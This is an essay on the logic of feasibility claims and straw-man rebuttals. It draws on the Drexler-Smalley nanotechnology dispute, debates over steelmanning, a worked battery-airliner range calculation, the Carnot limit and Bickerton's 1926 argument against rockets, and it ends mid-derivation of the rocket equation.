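# Whether refuting a simplified version of a proposal shows that the proposal is infeasible

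## What a feasibility claim says and how it gets simplified

A feasibility claim is a claim that at least one design or route would achieve a stated result under stated conditions. People make such claims about machines that nobody has built yet, and critics reply that the result cannot be achieved. Often the critics address a simpler version of the proposal, which leaves it unclear whether they have refuted the proposal itself or only the simpler version.

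In a well-known case from nanotechnology, the chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001) that molecular assemblers could never work because the fingers they used to handle atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Eric Drexler, who had proposed assemblers, replied in an open letter that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. Baum (2003) printed the letter in *Nanotechnology*, a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

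Both men were arguing about mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would position reacting molecules so that they bond at chosen sites. In a flask, molecules meet by chance in a solvent, and a chemist influences where bonds form by picking molecules that react more readily at one site than at another.

A molecular assembler is a proposed device that builds structures by mechanosynthesis. Drexler described the underlying idea in 1981 as molecular machinery that could position reactive groups to atomic precision. In 1986 he introduced the word "assembler" for devices that could bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern", according to the definition quoted by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded.

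In this report, "the full proposal" means what the advocates commit to in their most careful statement of it. A "simplified version" is any version that omits or changes part of the full proposal, no matter who produced it or why.

### Some design and every design

To call something feasible is to assert that some design for it works. To call it infeasible is to assert that every design fails. Let *d* stand for any possible design, and let W(*d*) mean that *d* achieves the stated result under the stated conditions. Then:

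- Feasible: ∃*d* W(*d*), "there is a design that works."
- Infeasible: ∀*d* ¬W(*d*), "for every design, it does not work."

Each statement is the exact denial of the other. A critic who shows that one particular design fails has established ¬W(*d*₁), which is compatible with both lines, whereas an engineer who gets one design to work has refuted the second. Drexler makes this point in his later book *Radical Abundance*. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, he compares a physical theory, which covers all systems and which one counterexample can refute, with an engineering design, which needs only one positive example. In another passage, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, he adds that it makes no difference how many earlier versions failed. Drexler has an obvious interest in putting it this way, but the logic is sound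 and applies to bridges as well as assemblers.

Smalley's conclusion covered every design. He wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world", according to excerpts from his article that Finney (2001) posted in a mailing-list message, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Such a conclusion needs a premise that holds for every design, and sometimes there is one. For example, conservation of energy rules out all perpetual motion machines that would do work without a source of energy, including those nobody has designed yet. A critic can therefore show that a proposal is infeasible, but refuting designs one at a time is enough only if someone has first shown that the list of designs is complete.

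A success also refutes only the impossibility claim that it contradicts. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones points to the living cell, which is full of machines that build molecules with great precision. Cells refute any claim that machinery cannot work at the scale of single molecules, but they do not show that a dry, rigid, computer-controlled machine could do the same job, since they work in water and on quite different principles.

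A design works only if all its essential parts work and all its necessary steps succeed, so one fatal fault is enough to make it fail. A competent critic can therefore refute a design quickly and correctly but still be far from showing that the goal is infeasible, because a different design might achieve it.

The same holds for a research programme, meaning a sustained effort that tries one design after another. Suppose a programme has ten candidate designs, each with an independent one-in-five chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. After the first design fails, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent, so the failure is very weak evidence against the programme. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the first design failed because of some chemical fact that rules out the other nine as well, the chance drops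 to zero. How strongly a failure counts against the programme therefore depends on its cause.

This does not entitle advocates to keep saying that some other design will work. If they never describe that design, no single failure can refute their claim, but they have also given nobody a reason to believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes Drexler's ideas seriously, and in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* he rejects the argument that nanotechnology must be pseudoscience because nobody has ever seen it. But he calls the possibility of diamondoid nanosystems (molecular machines built from diamond-like materials) only a best guess, based on abstract and fallible reasoning from known science.

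The strength of a feasibility claim depends on the stated result as much as on the word "some". Taken literally, the 1986 definition of an assembler describes a device that can make nearly every stable arrangement of atoms. A critic could refute the claim that such a device is feasible by finding a large class of stable structures that no assembler could make. Drexler's 2003 letter defines assemblers more modestly, as devices that guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The same discovery would not refute the feasibility of these assemblers, because a device that made only some useful structures would still fit the definition. Two people can therefore both use the word "assembler" while arguing about claims of very different strength.

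### Five things "feasible" can mean

The word "feasible" causes trouble of its own, because people use it for at least five different claims:

- The thing breaks no physical law.
- A working design for it exists.
- A route leads to it from the tools we have now.
- It is worth building at its cost.
- Somebody can build it by a given date.

Jones's post takes up these questions more or less separately and answers them differently. It discusses the scheme that Drexler (1992) set out in *Nanosystems*, a technical book on machines that would build things by mechanosynthesis. Jones finds no obvious violation of physical law. He is more critical of the design, because many of the proposals lack detail and vital components remain "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism. He sees a huge gap in the route to building such machines, and notes that the advocates themselves disagree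 about how to cross it. Drexler favours starting with soft, biology-like systems, while fellow advocates Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle favour going more directly to diamond-like materials. On cost, Jones says that the answer depends on what one wants the technology for, and that other kinds of nanotechnology may do more, sooner, in medicine or information processing.

The second sense is ambiguous, because "a working design exists" can mean that somebody has written one down or that there is one to be found. Black boxes count heavily against the claim on the first reading and much less on the second. Advocates have sometimes conceded that no complete design has been written down. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper on how to combine molecular fabricators into a factory, states that there is no complete design for the fabricator itself. The paper also separates "feasible" from "worthwhile",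 a distinction most participants are less careful to make.

Four of the five claims can be ordered so that each implies the next. If somebody can build the thing by 2040, then a route to it exists. If a route exists, then so does a working design, even if nobody has found it yet. If a design works, then no physical law forbids it. A proof that physical law forbids the thing therefore refutes all five claims, while a proof that the date is wrong refutes only the claim about the date. The fifth claim, that the thing is worth its cost, also implies that somebody can build it, but many things that people could build are not worth the money.

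Jones gives a short example of a rebuttal that applies to only one level of a feasibility claim. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, had written that a fabricator "within a decade is plausible". Jones replied that this would be highly implausible even if all the underlying science were under control and only the development work remained. If he is right, the group's timetable fails, but his own statement that the scheme does not obviously break physical laws is unaffected. Jones thinks the scheme would be much harder than its proponents believe, but readers would take him for a supporter if they saw only his remark about physical law, or for someone who thinks it impossible if they saw only his remark about the decade.

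### Straw man, weak man and hollow man

When a critic addresses the wrong level or the wrong design, people usually call the criticism a "straw man". Philosophers who study argument now divide that complaint into three types.

A straw man is a distorted version of someone's actual position. Walton's *The straw man fallacy* starts from a definition by the logicians Johnson and Blair, in which one arguer attributes position Q to another whose real position is R, then criticises Q as though the other held it. One common way to turn R into Q is to leave out the opponent's qualifications. Aikin and Casey (2014) give an example in *Don't Feed The Trolls*. One philosopher reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its expensive and stressful system of conference job interviews. A colleague rejects the suggestion on the grounds that completely abandoning the system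 would be undesirable, although nobody had suggested abandoning it.

A weak man is a real position, accurately reported, but the weakest one available. Talisse and Aikin (2006) drew attention to this form in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. Their point, as Ribeiro (2008) explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, was that a critic can misrepresent the state of a debate by choosing a weak opponent, even while quoting that opponent correctly. Aikin and Casey's example concerns the movement for eating locally grown food. Its supporters say that local farming uses less petroleum-based fertiliser, saves fuel on transport and sustains local economies. The critic argues that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered the other two reasons.

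A hollow man is a position that nobody holds, often introduced with the phrase "some say". Aikin and Casey cite a 2012 newspaper column in which Peggy Noonan claimed that "some left-wing men" believed their support for abortion rights entitled them to insult women in public life. Noonan identified no one who believed this.

Technical debates are especially open to a subtler kind of hollow man. Walton quotes the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan on the habit of taking one premise from some members of a party and a second premise from others, then attributing the conclusion to the whole party. There may be no one who holds both premises. A critic of nanotechnology could do this by accident, by joining Drexler's starting point to Freitas and Merkle's plan for what to build first, and then showing that the two do not fit together.

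The weak man does the most damage in feasibility disputes because a feasibility claim is that some design would work. If advocates have put forward six designs, the worst of them still has real defenders, and refuting it is legitimate. The refutation becomes a weak man only when the critic goes on to conclude that the goal is infeasible. Aikin and Casey similarly hold that distorting, selecting or inventing a position is fallacious only when the arguer uses it to close the discussion too early or to portray the other side as not worth hearing.

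Labels such as "straw man" describe how a critic has treated an opponent, but feasibility depends on chemistry and engineering, so a critic can attack a straw man and still be right that the proposal is impossible. Applying the labels also takes knowledge of the subject. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, observe that the only way to detect the misrepresentation is to know the correct representation, and few onlookers know it when the proposal fills a thick technical book.

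### Simplifying without bad faith

Simplified versions of a proposal can usually be explained without assuming dishonesty. Advocates produce many of them, starting with their popular writing. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book for general readers, Drexler (2023) says that the new technology "will handle individual atoms and molecules with control and precision". A reader could easily picture tiny tweezers. His 1981 abstract instead describes positioning reactive groups. Freitas and Merkle later clarified in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that "atomically precise" describes the finished product, not the method of making it.

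Most people encounter only the popular version of a proposal. In the comments under Jones's post on Soft Machines, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, wrote that he and Jones were among the rather small minority of physicists who had read *Nanosystems*. He added that the vast majority of nanoscale scientists at a recent workshop knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond the "grey goo" mythology, the tale of runaway replicating machines. This is one physicist's impression of one field, but it fits the general pattern that specialists argue against the version they have heard.

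Pictures simplify a proposal because they have to show a specific case. Baum's feature includes a drawing of a single reaction, in which one tool moves a small carbon-bearing molecule into place, twists it through 90 degrees to break one bond, and pulls to break the other. The drawing illustrates mechanosynthesis clearly, but readers cannot tell from a drawing which features the proposal needs and which the illustrator merely had to choose.

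Ribeiro asks whether philosophy professors commit the selection form of the straw man in their ordinary duties. Aikin and Casey, who take up his discussion, say that teachers simplify because of historical interest, ease of teaching and availability. They think much of this is harmless. A student can learn a good deal by starting with a bad argument for a view and taking it apart, provided nobody tells her that there are no better arguments for it.

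Feasibility can also be argued by calculation. Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, the use of present science to study machines that present tools cannot build. One of its rules, as quoted on Goodreads, is to ask only questions that current science can answer. An engineer using this method picks a design that is easy to analyse, even if nobody would finally build it, and adds a generous safety margin where the models are rough. If the predictions might be off by 10 per cent for reasons nobody understands, Drexler advises adding a margin of 50 per cent and moving on. If the design would work, it sets a lower bound on what the technology can do.

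Readers tend to mistake a worked example for the whole proposal. *Nanosystems* spends much of its detail on diamond-like materials, but a commenter named Chris protested under Jones's post that the book was never just about diamond and had no space to cover other solids in detail. Moriarty reasonably replied that diamond was a very good choice, since it offers one of the few surfaces suitable for site-by-site modification, but that even this case lacked detail. He expected similar problems of surface physics and chemistry in every other system anyone proposed. An advocate who says the diamond design was only an example still has to show that some other material would avoid the objection.

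## Finding the version a rebuttal has to answer

Critics often answer whichever version of a proposal they heard first. Finding a better target takes five steps:

1. Choose the most technically specific statement by the ablest advocates, and note its date.
2. List what that statement commits them to, and mark each item as essential or illustrative.
3. Restate the proposal so that an advocate accepts the restatement.
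4. Decide whether to repair any gaps in it.
5. Where advocates disagree, say whose version the rebuttal answers.

The aim is to find the strongest version, meaning the one that is hardest to refute among those that advocates accept as their own.

In an invented example, a magazine reports that battery-powered airliners will soon cross the Atlantic. The start-up behind the story has published a glossy brochure, and the company's chief engineer has written a sixty-page design study, dated March 2025, for a small airliner that would fly 300 km routes on batteries alone.

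### Choosing a statement and dating it

The critic should answer the design study, because it contains numbers that others can check. The most capable advocate is usually whoever did the calculations, who may be much less famous than the people promoting the idea.

The date matters because advocates change their minds. In his essay *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, first published in 2007, Yudkowsky told critics of transhumanist ideas that they had to challenge the philosopher Nick Bostrom or himself "post-2003". When a reader at Overcoming Bias asked what had happened in 2003, Yudkowsky replied that the date applied only to him and that he had had his "Bayesian enlightenment". It is somewhat self-serving for an advocate to name himself as an opponent critics must answer and to choose the date from which his work counts. Still, a critic who had refuted one of his essays from 2001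 would have wanted to know that he no longer stood by it.

Yudkowsky bases his case for seeking out the strongest advocates on a rule about evidence. An observation counts against a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In a later version of the essay, quoted in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, he observes that many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers. Flying-saucer cults would probably form whether or not aliens were visiting, so they are little evidence against alien visitors. Similarly, magazines would print silly articles about battery airliners whether or not anyone could build one, so a silly article is almost no evidence that the aircraft is infeasible.

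There are exceptions, such as one described by a commenter at Overcoming Bias. Suppose ninety of a hundred measuring devices are broken and answer at random, while the other ten are reliable. Ninety devices read A and ten read B. If B is true and the reliable devices never err, the ten that read B must be the reliable ones, so finding that any of them is broken refutes B. The same reasoning applies to a proposal with very few supporters. If only eight engineers have ever endorsed a design, and a critic finds that the first five she contacts never did the calculation, she has some evidence against the design. But she would have to examine the supporters as a group, which most critics don't do when they pick out a bad article.

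The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a related practice for critics to apply to their own objections. As *Least convenient possible world* describes it, the critic imagines that every circumstance is unfavorable to her objection, then asks whether she still rejects the idea. Suppose she says that battery airliners will fail because they take two hours to charge. She should imagine that they charge in five minutes. If she still thinks they will fail, charging time was never her main reason, and she should say what was.

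This technique needs a limit when the question is feasibility. In a moral thought experiment, people can stipulate away any inconvenient fact because they are trying to isolate a principle, but feasibility depends on the facts. A critic who imagines batteries that hold twenty times as much energy has assumed the answer. She should grant the advocates every convenient detail that is compatible with known science and with the conditions they have set, but no others.

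### Separating commitments from illustrations

Establishing what somebody is committed to can be hard even with the text in hand, because, as Walton notes, it depends on interpreting what that person meant. For a technical proposal, it helps to remove an item and see whether the claim still stands. The engineer in the invented study promises an airliner that carries paying passengers 300 km, uses only batteries, and complies with current safety rules. If she dropped any of these, she would be proposing something else. Her drawings also show six propellers and batteries inside the wings. The number of propellers looks like something she could change freely. The wing batteries are harder to classify, because storing the weight there might let her build a lighter structure, and she may be relying on that to make batteries 30 per cent of the aircraft's total mass. If so, her claim depends on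 the 30 per cent, and she needs either the wing batteries or another way to reach that figure.

Making the list keeps the critic from writing at length about propellers, and agreeing to it makes it hard for the engineer to say afterwards that 300 km was only an illustration.

### Restating the proposal to an advocate's satisfaction

The list so far is only the critic's reading, and advocates are well placed to correct it. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a set of rules that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic first restates the other person's position so clearly and fairly that she wishes she had put it that way. He may criticise it only after he has also listed the points on which they agree, especially any that are not widely accepted, and mentioned anything he has learned from her.

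Listing the points of agreement is courteous, and it also saves work. If the critic and the engineer accept the same formula for an aircraft's range, they need to argue only about the numbers that go into it.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a more demanding test at Econlib (2011), which he called an ideological Turing test after the test in which a machine tries to pass for human. Paul Krugman, also an economist, had claimed in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet against him. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan regards the ability to pass as a sign of objectivity, and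 adds that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it.

The result depends heavily on who the judges are. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives. The judges also must not know who is who. When the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried to write as a liberal on his blog, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he attributed this partly to readers already knowing his real views and partly to his using little aggressive rhetoric. His second explanation suggests that the test can reward mimicry. For judging a technical proposal, it is enough for the critic to get the beliefs and reasoning right.

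A full test for the battery airliner would mix the critic's one-page summary with summaries by the company's own staff, and ask battery-aircraft engineers elsewhere to identify the critic's. Few critics would go to that trouble. A reader of another post at Econlib (2011) described a simpler format, a debate in which each speaker has to restate the other's position to the other's satisfaction. He complained that he could find few recent examples. In practice, a critic can send the summary to the engineer and ask for corrections.

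Even so, an advocate's approval does not prove that a restatement is accurate. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that a straw man can deceive the person whose argument it distorts, although most writers on the subject assume that it can deceive only onlookers, since people know what they meant. She imagines Susan, who leaves her job in the early 1970s because of what people would later call sexual harassment. Susan has no term for it and gives her father a jumbled account. He replies that there are annoying people in every job. She accepts this description of her reasons and begs for her job back the next day. Stevens thinks the same can happen to people who once reasoned carefully but have forgotten some of the steps. The distorted argument may then replace the original in their minds, making the original harder to recover.

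Technical advocates face the second danger. An engineer who settled on a battery mass three years ago may remember the figure but forget why she chose it. If a critic suggests a plausible but worse reason, she may accept it. The critic should therefore check a summary against the written study even after the advocate approves it. The study also helps when an advocate rejects every summary, because the critic can quote the passages the summary is based on.

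### Deciding whether to repair the gaps

Suppose the engineer has approved the summary, but the design has a fault that looks fixable. Repairing an argument before answering it is called steelmanning. Its supporters often quote the blogger Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that if you are interested in producing truth, you "will fix your opponents' arguments for them".

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opposes making steelmanning a general duty. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he calls it useful for a few purposes, such as brainstorming. He argues that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that replacing her belief with a better one makes it harder to find out what she believes or to notice her mistakes. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator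 GiveWell, who finds "steel-man" versions of his own arguments unsatisfying to engage with because they rarely resemble his views. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that the supposed improvement usually turns out weaker than the original. This is plausible for technical subjects, where a critic who knows little about aircraft might try to improve an engineer's proposal by filling half the airliner with batteries, and then show that the structure would be too weak.

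Zack M. Davis replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that he usually cares more about the world than about other people's models of it. If someone criticises his ideas badly, but a repaired version of the criticism would expose a real weakness, he wants to hear the repaired version. He compares this to how programmers routinely accept a colleague's suggested change with further edits, and nobody feels misrepresented. He concedes that people who believe they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and recommends the ideological Turing test for those cases.

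Davis also complains that Yudkowsky's circle approved of fixing opponents' arguments in 2008 but disapproved by 2017. That change may be real, but Yudkowsky's own two pieces of advice are compatible. He tells critics to look for the best version that an able advocate actually holds, and not to attribute an invented version to her.

A commenter at Econlib distinguishes reading each step of a particular argument as generously as possible from looking for the best case for the position, whoever makes it. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing the two. Bensinger's objections are mainly about how to treat a particular person's argument, while Davis is mostly defending the search for good arguments from any source.

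Davis's position is stronger for someone who wants to know whether a thing can be built, provided that the critic labels any repairs as the critic's own. A working design shows that the thing can be built no matter who thought of it, so a critic who sees an easy fix should report both that the design fails as written and what it does with the fix. Labeling the fix largely addresses Bensinger's worry, because readers won't mistake it for the engineer's work.

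Critics can't be expected to design every machine they doubt, so their duty to repair a proposal can reasonably end where the repair would require an invention. A critic should mention a different motor that is already on sale if it would solve the problem, but she can leave the problem unsolved, and say so, if the solution needs a battery chemistry that nobody has demonstrated. An unsolved problem means that the advocates have not yet made their case, which is a weaker finding than infeasibility.

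Repairing an argument too much is also an error. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, use the term "iron man fallacy" for inappropriately reconstructing someone's argument in a stronger form. They accept that many such reconstructions are appropriate, and they use the difference between appropriate and inappropriate ones to define the limits of open-mindedness. In The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*, a report on an earlier presentation of the idea, they recount that their commentator, James Freeman, largely agreed with the thesis but thought the examples were bad.

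Suppose a journalist sees that the batteries in the engineer's airliner design are too heavy, silently substitutes much lighter ones, and writes that the design works. Investors will then think the company has a workable aircraft when it does not. In Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, the economist Noah Smith describes a request that carried a similar risk. An editor at the Washington Post asked him to make the strongest possible case for Donald Trump's economic proposals, on the theory that readers would then find the criticisms of them more persuasive. Smith refused because he thinks it is usually a bad idea to make arguments look stronger than they are. Government policy calls for extra caution because officials carry out the plan they have, and a columnist's improved version may never reach them.

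### Naming whose version is at issue

Advocates of the same goal often disagree about how to reach it, as Drexler, Freitas and Merkle do about the route to molecular manufacturing. A critic who writes that "supporters of battery aviation" rely on an assumption should therefore say which ones do.

Suppose a professor also favours battery airliners, but expects them in 2040 and only with much better batteries. Rebutting the engineer's 2025 design does not rebut the professor's view. The critic could answer him separately, or state her conclusion narrowly enough that it clearly excludes his view. She must avoid the composite hollow man, which here would combine the engineer's early date with the professor's advanced batteries.

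If the professor rejects the engineer's design because he thinks current batteries are too heavy, the critic can point out that an informed supporter of the goal agrees with her main point about that design.

### When the weak version is the right target

Refuting a weak version of a proposal is legitimate as long as the critic does not claim to have settled the whole question, and it is most useful when people are acting on that version. If a transport minister has read the magazine and is about to fund a transatlantic battery airliner, a critic should explain why that aircraft could not make the crossing. She should not have to answer the 300 km design first, because the minister is not proposing to fund it. The critic should conclude only that this programme rests on a mistake, which leaves open whether the regional airliner can fly.

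Advocates also bear some responsibility for which version critics answer. If the company used the magazine article to raise money and never corrected it, its engineer has little reason to complain that critics answered the article. She can still truthfully say that the rebuttal does not apply to her design.

### The objection that nobody can read everything

Critics may object that they do not have time to find the strongest version of every view they reject. Most people who dismiss homeopathy have never read a homeopathic journal. Davis admits that he could not pass an ideological Turing test for extrasensory perception. He already has strong reasons to doubt it and does not have time to learn why others believe in it.

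Scott Alexander goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defending people who decline to act on clever arguments they cannot evaluate. He suggests that a very able engineer may be unusually easy to persuade of something terrible, because he has never been fooled by an argument too sophisticated for him. Someone who has often been fooled will sensibly be slower to act on an argument just because it sounds good.

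These are good reasons to remain unpersuaded and to spend one's time on something else, but they don't justify claiming a refutation. Someone who has never looked at the engineer's study can reasonably say, "I doubt it, and I have not checked." To say that battery airliners cannot work, they need reasons that apply to the designs they have not read.

He might have such grounds. One of Caplan's commenters remarked that if someone shows him a proof that one equals five, he does not need to find the line where they divided by zero. He is right, because arithmetic rules out every such proof in advance. But in the same comment he said that people could safely ignore those who warn of global warming, and there he had no general result to rely on, only his distrust of their data. Another commenter replied that he had once dismissed conservatism and libertarianism in this way, and changed his views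 only after he stopped.

A critic of battery airliners may need to read only one careful study, if she chooses it well, rather than everything that enthusiasts have written. Advocates can help by keeping a short, current statement of their claims. If they will not say which of their forty documents to answer, a critic can fairly choose one herself and state her choice.

### How far the battery airliner flies

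The engineer's aircraft can now be put through a calculation. All of its figures are invented for the example. For level flight at a steady speed:

Range = (energy per kg / g) × lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency × battery mass fraction

"Energy per kg" is the energy stored in each kilogram of battery, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The lift-to-drag ratio is the lift holding the aircraft up divided by the air resistance it meets. Efficiency is the share of the stored energy that pushes the aircraft forward, and the battery mass fraction is the batteries' share of the aircraft's total mass.

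The formula comes from setting the energy needed for a flight equal to the energy available. An aircraft of mass *m* in level flight needs lift equal to its weight, *mg*, so its drag is *mg* divided by the lift-to-drag ratio. The energy needed is that drag times the distance flown. The energy available is the product of *m*, the battery mass fraction, the battery's energy per kilogram and the efficiency. Both sides contain *m*, so it cancels. The calculation is simpler for a battery-powered aircraft than for a jet, because a jet gets lighter as it burns fuel.

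The engineer assumes 250 watt-hours per kilogram, a lift-to-drag ratio of 18, an efficiency of 0.8 and a battery mass fraction of 0.3. Since 250 watt-hours is 900,000 joules, the range is:

(900,000 / 9.81) × 18 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 396,000 m, or about 396 km.

London to New York is roughly 5,500 km, about fourteen times as far. A critic can make this rebuttal more general by setting the battery mass fraction to 1, which describes an aircraft made entirely of batteries, with no wings, seats or passengers. Even this impossible aircraft would fly only about 1,320 km, so no rearrangement of the batteries would let the magazine's airliner make the trip without much better batteries or far better aerodynamics.

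The engineer can accept all of that and carry on, because 396 km is more than the 300 km she promised. If the critic's headline is that battery airliners are impossible, it is wrong about her aircraft.

A second critic notices that the study commits to current safety rules, which require airliners to carry reserve energy in case they must wait to land or divert to another airport. Suppose the required reserve is about 45 minutes of flying, or 300 km at 400 km/h. That leaves 96 km of the aircraft's 396 km range for the scheduled journey. A 300 km route would need a total range of 600 km, about 50% more than the aircraft has. This rebuttal does weaken the version the engineer proposed, on conditions she accepted.

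It leaves open whether some other regional design would work. To reach 600 km by changing only one figure, she would need about 380 watt-hours per kilogram, a lift-to-drag ratio of about 27, or batteries making up 45 per cent of the aircraft's mass. Smaller improvements to all three, to 300 watt-hours per kilogram, a ratio of 20 and a battery share of 34 per cent, would also give almost exactly 600 km. A fair critic would report that combination and add that one aircraft may not be able to achieve all three, since carrying more battery leaves less mass for structure and passengers.

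The engineer would probably contest the reserve next, because it comes from a regulator, while changing any of the other figures would mean withdrawing part of her own study. She might argue that an aircraft flying a short route near several airports needs a smaller reserve. But to keep the 300 km route, she would have to persuade the regulator to accept a reserve of 96 km, or about 14 minutes of flight. She could instead install a small fuel-burning generator for emergencies, but then the airliner would no longer run on batteries alone.

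## Testing whether a refutation carries over to the full proposal

The calculation that ruled out the magazine's transatlantic airliner did not rule out the engineer's own 300 km design. A refutation *carries over* when the failure of the simplified version implies that the full proposal also fails.

Let F be the set of all designs that would fulfil the full proposal if they worked, and let S be the set of all designs that the simplified version covers. Refuting the simplified version shows that no design in S works. The implications for F depend on how the two sets overlap.

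An *easier version* drops requirements, so anything that satisfies the full proposal also satisfies it. F is therefore a subset of S, and refuting all of S refutes all of F. For example, showing that nobody can lift a certain stone with two hands also shows that nobody can lift it with one.

A *narrower version* adds a specific design or condition that the full proposal does not need. S is then only a part of F, so refuting S does not rule out the rest of F. For example, if nobody can lift a stone with the left hand alone, somebody may still be able to lift it with both hands.

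The complaint "that isn't what we proposed" can be true and make no difference. If a critic shows that a version that is easier to achieve fails, the full proposal fails too. The complaint has force when the critic's version leaves out something that could have helped the proposal work.

### An engine that beats the ideal

An inventor claims to have an engine that draws heat from a source at 400 K (127 °C), releases waste heat at 300 K (27 °C), and turns 60 per cent of the heat it draws into work. A critic can refute this claim without examining the engine's design.

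Consider 1,000 joules of heat leaving the hot source. Heat flowing at a given temperature carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the absolute temperature, so the source loses 1,000 / 400 = 2.5 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall. The cold side must therefore gain at least 2.5 joules per kelvin, which at 300 K means at least 750 joules of waste heat. At most 250 joules remain for work. In general:

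Maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature) = 1 − 300/400 = 25 per cent.

Physicists call this the Carnot limit. Only an ideal engine with no friction or leaks could reach it, and such an engine would have to run infinitely slowly.

A refutation based on an ideal heat engine also applies to an inventor's real engine, even if the critic never discusses its pistons, valves or pipes. The ideal engine leaves out only losses that the real engine must have. No arrangement of parts can raise the real engine's efficiency above the limit that holds for every engine working between the same two temperatures.

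He can avoid the refutation only by changing the claim. If waste heat still leaves at 300 K, an ideal engine would need a source at 750 K to reach 60 per cent. Or he might explain that he meant 60 per cent of the theoretical maximum, which is 15 per cent overall and breaks no physical law. In that case the critic has refuted a claim he never meant to make, and they can only dispute whether his brochure made his meaning clear.

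### What the argument rules out, whatever its target

Sometimes a critic gets the proposal wrong and still refutes it. For example, a geologist might argue against a creationist in the belief that she thinks the Earth is 4,000 years old, when she actually thinks it is 6,000 years old. Neither of the set relations above applies, because the two positions do not overlap. But if his evidence is radiometric dating, which gives an age of about 4.5 billion years, his mistake is harmless because the same measurements refute both figures.

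The geologist's mistake would matter if his evidence were, for example, the remains of a 5,000-year-old village, because they would refute the belief he attributed to her but not her actual belief.

The judge should therefore look beyond the version the critic named and identify R, the set of everything the argument excludes. The refutation carries over if all of F lies inside R, which can happen even when S describes the proposal poorly.

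One common way for R to cover all of F is a shared step. The argument has two premises:

- Every design in F needs step *p*.
- Step *p* is impossible under the stated conditions.

If both are true, nothing in F works, and it does not matter what else the critic simplified. For example, people occasionally propose sending messages faster than light using entangled particles, whose measured properties remain correlated at any distance. The schemes use different particles, detectors and codes, but all of them need an action on one particle to change the statistics that a distant observer sees in the other, and quantum mechanics does not allow that. A critic who says the device uses electrons when it uses photons has therefore still refuted it, despite the error.

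The first premise is often weaker than the second because it covers every design, including those that nobody has drawn yet. Smalley, for example, needed the premise that any assembler would have to grip atoms with fingers. The second premise usually gets most of the attention because it contains the physics.

An openly stated premise can still be false. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb declared that "no possible combination" of known substances, known machinery and known forces could make a practical flying machine. This claim had the right scope because it covered all of F, and he fairly acknowledged that a wholly new discovery might change the answer. But his argument did not support his conclusion, and the Wright brothers later flew a winged machine powered by a gasoline engine.

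### Bickerton's rocket

Newcomb's case appears in Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which Arsov (2025) excerpts at length in *Quotes*. Clarke's favourite example is a 1926 paper in which Professor A. W. Bickerton attacked the "foolish idea of shooting at the moon". Bickerton's argument is short enough to check in full.

Bickerton wrote that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles per second to escape the Earth. At that speed, each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", yields less than 1,500 calories per gram. So "even had the explosive nothing to carry", it would have only a tenth of the energy needed to escape, and the proposal appeared to be "basically impossible".

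Clarke's quotation omits parts of the passage, marked by dots, but includes the step that matters. The arithmetic is also correct. Seven miles per second is about 11,265 metres per second, and half the square of that speed is 63.5 million joules per kilogram, or about 15,180 calories per gram.

Clarke finds two errors in Bickerton's argument. Bickerton chose a violent explosive instead of an energetic fuel such as kerosene with liquid oxygen, which contains much more energy for its weight. He also assumed that the fuel had to escape from the Earth, but a rocket can burn all of it quite close to the ground and leave it behind.

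Only the second error defeats Bickerton's argument. Hydrogen burning in oxygen, one of the best rocket mixtures, yields a little over 3,000 calories per gram, about a fifth of what he required. His argument would have reached the same conclusion even if he had chosen the best chemical fuel.

The rocket equation shows how much difference the second error makes. A rocket of mass *m* throws a small mass of gas, d*m*, backwards at a speed *u* relative to itself. Momentum must balance, so the rocket gains speed d*v* = *u* d*m* / *m*. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from *m*₀ at launch to *m*₁ at burnout gives:

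Total gain in speed = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

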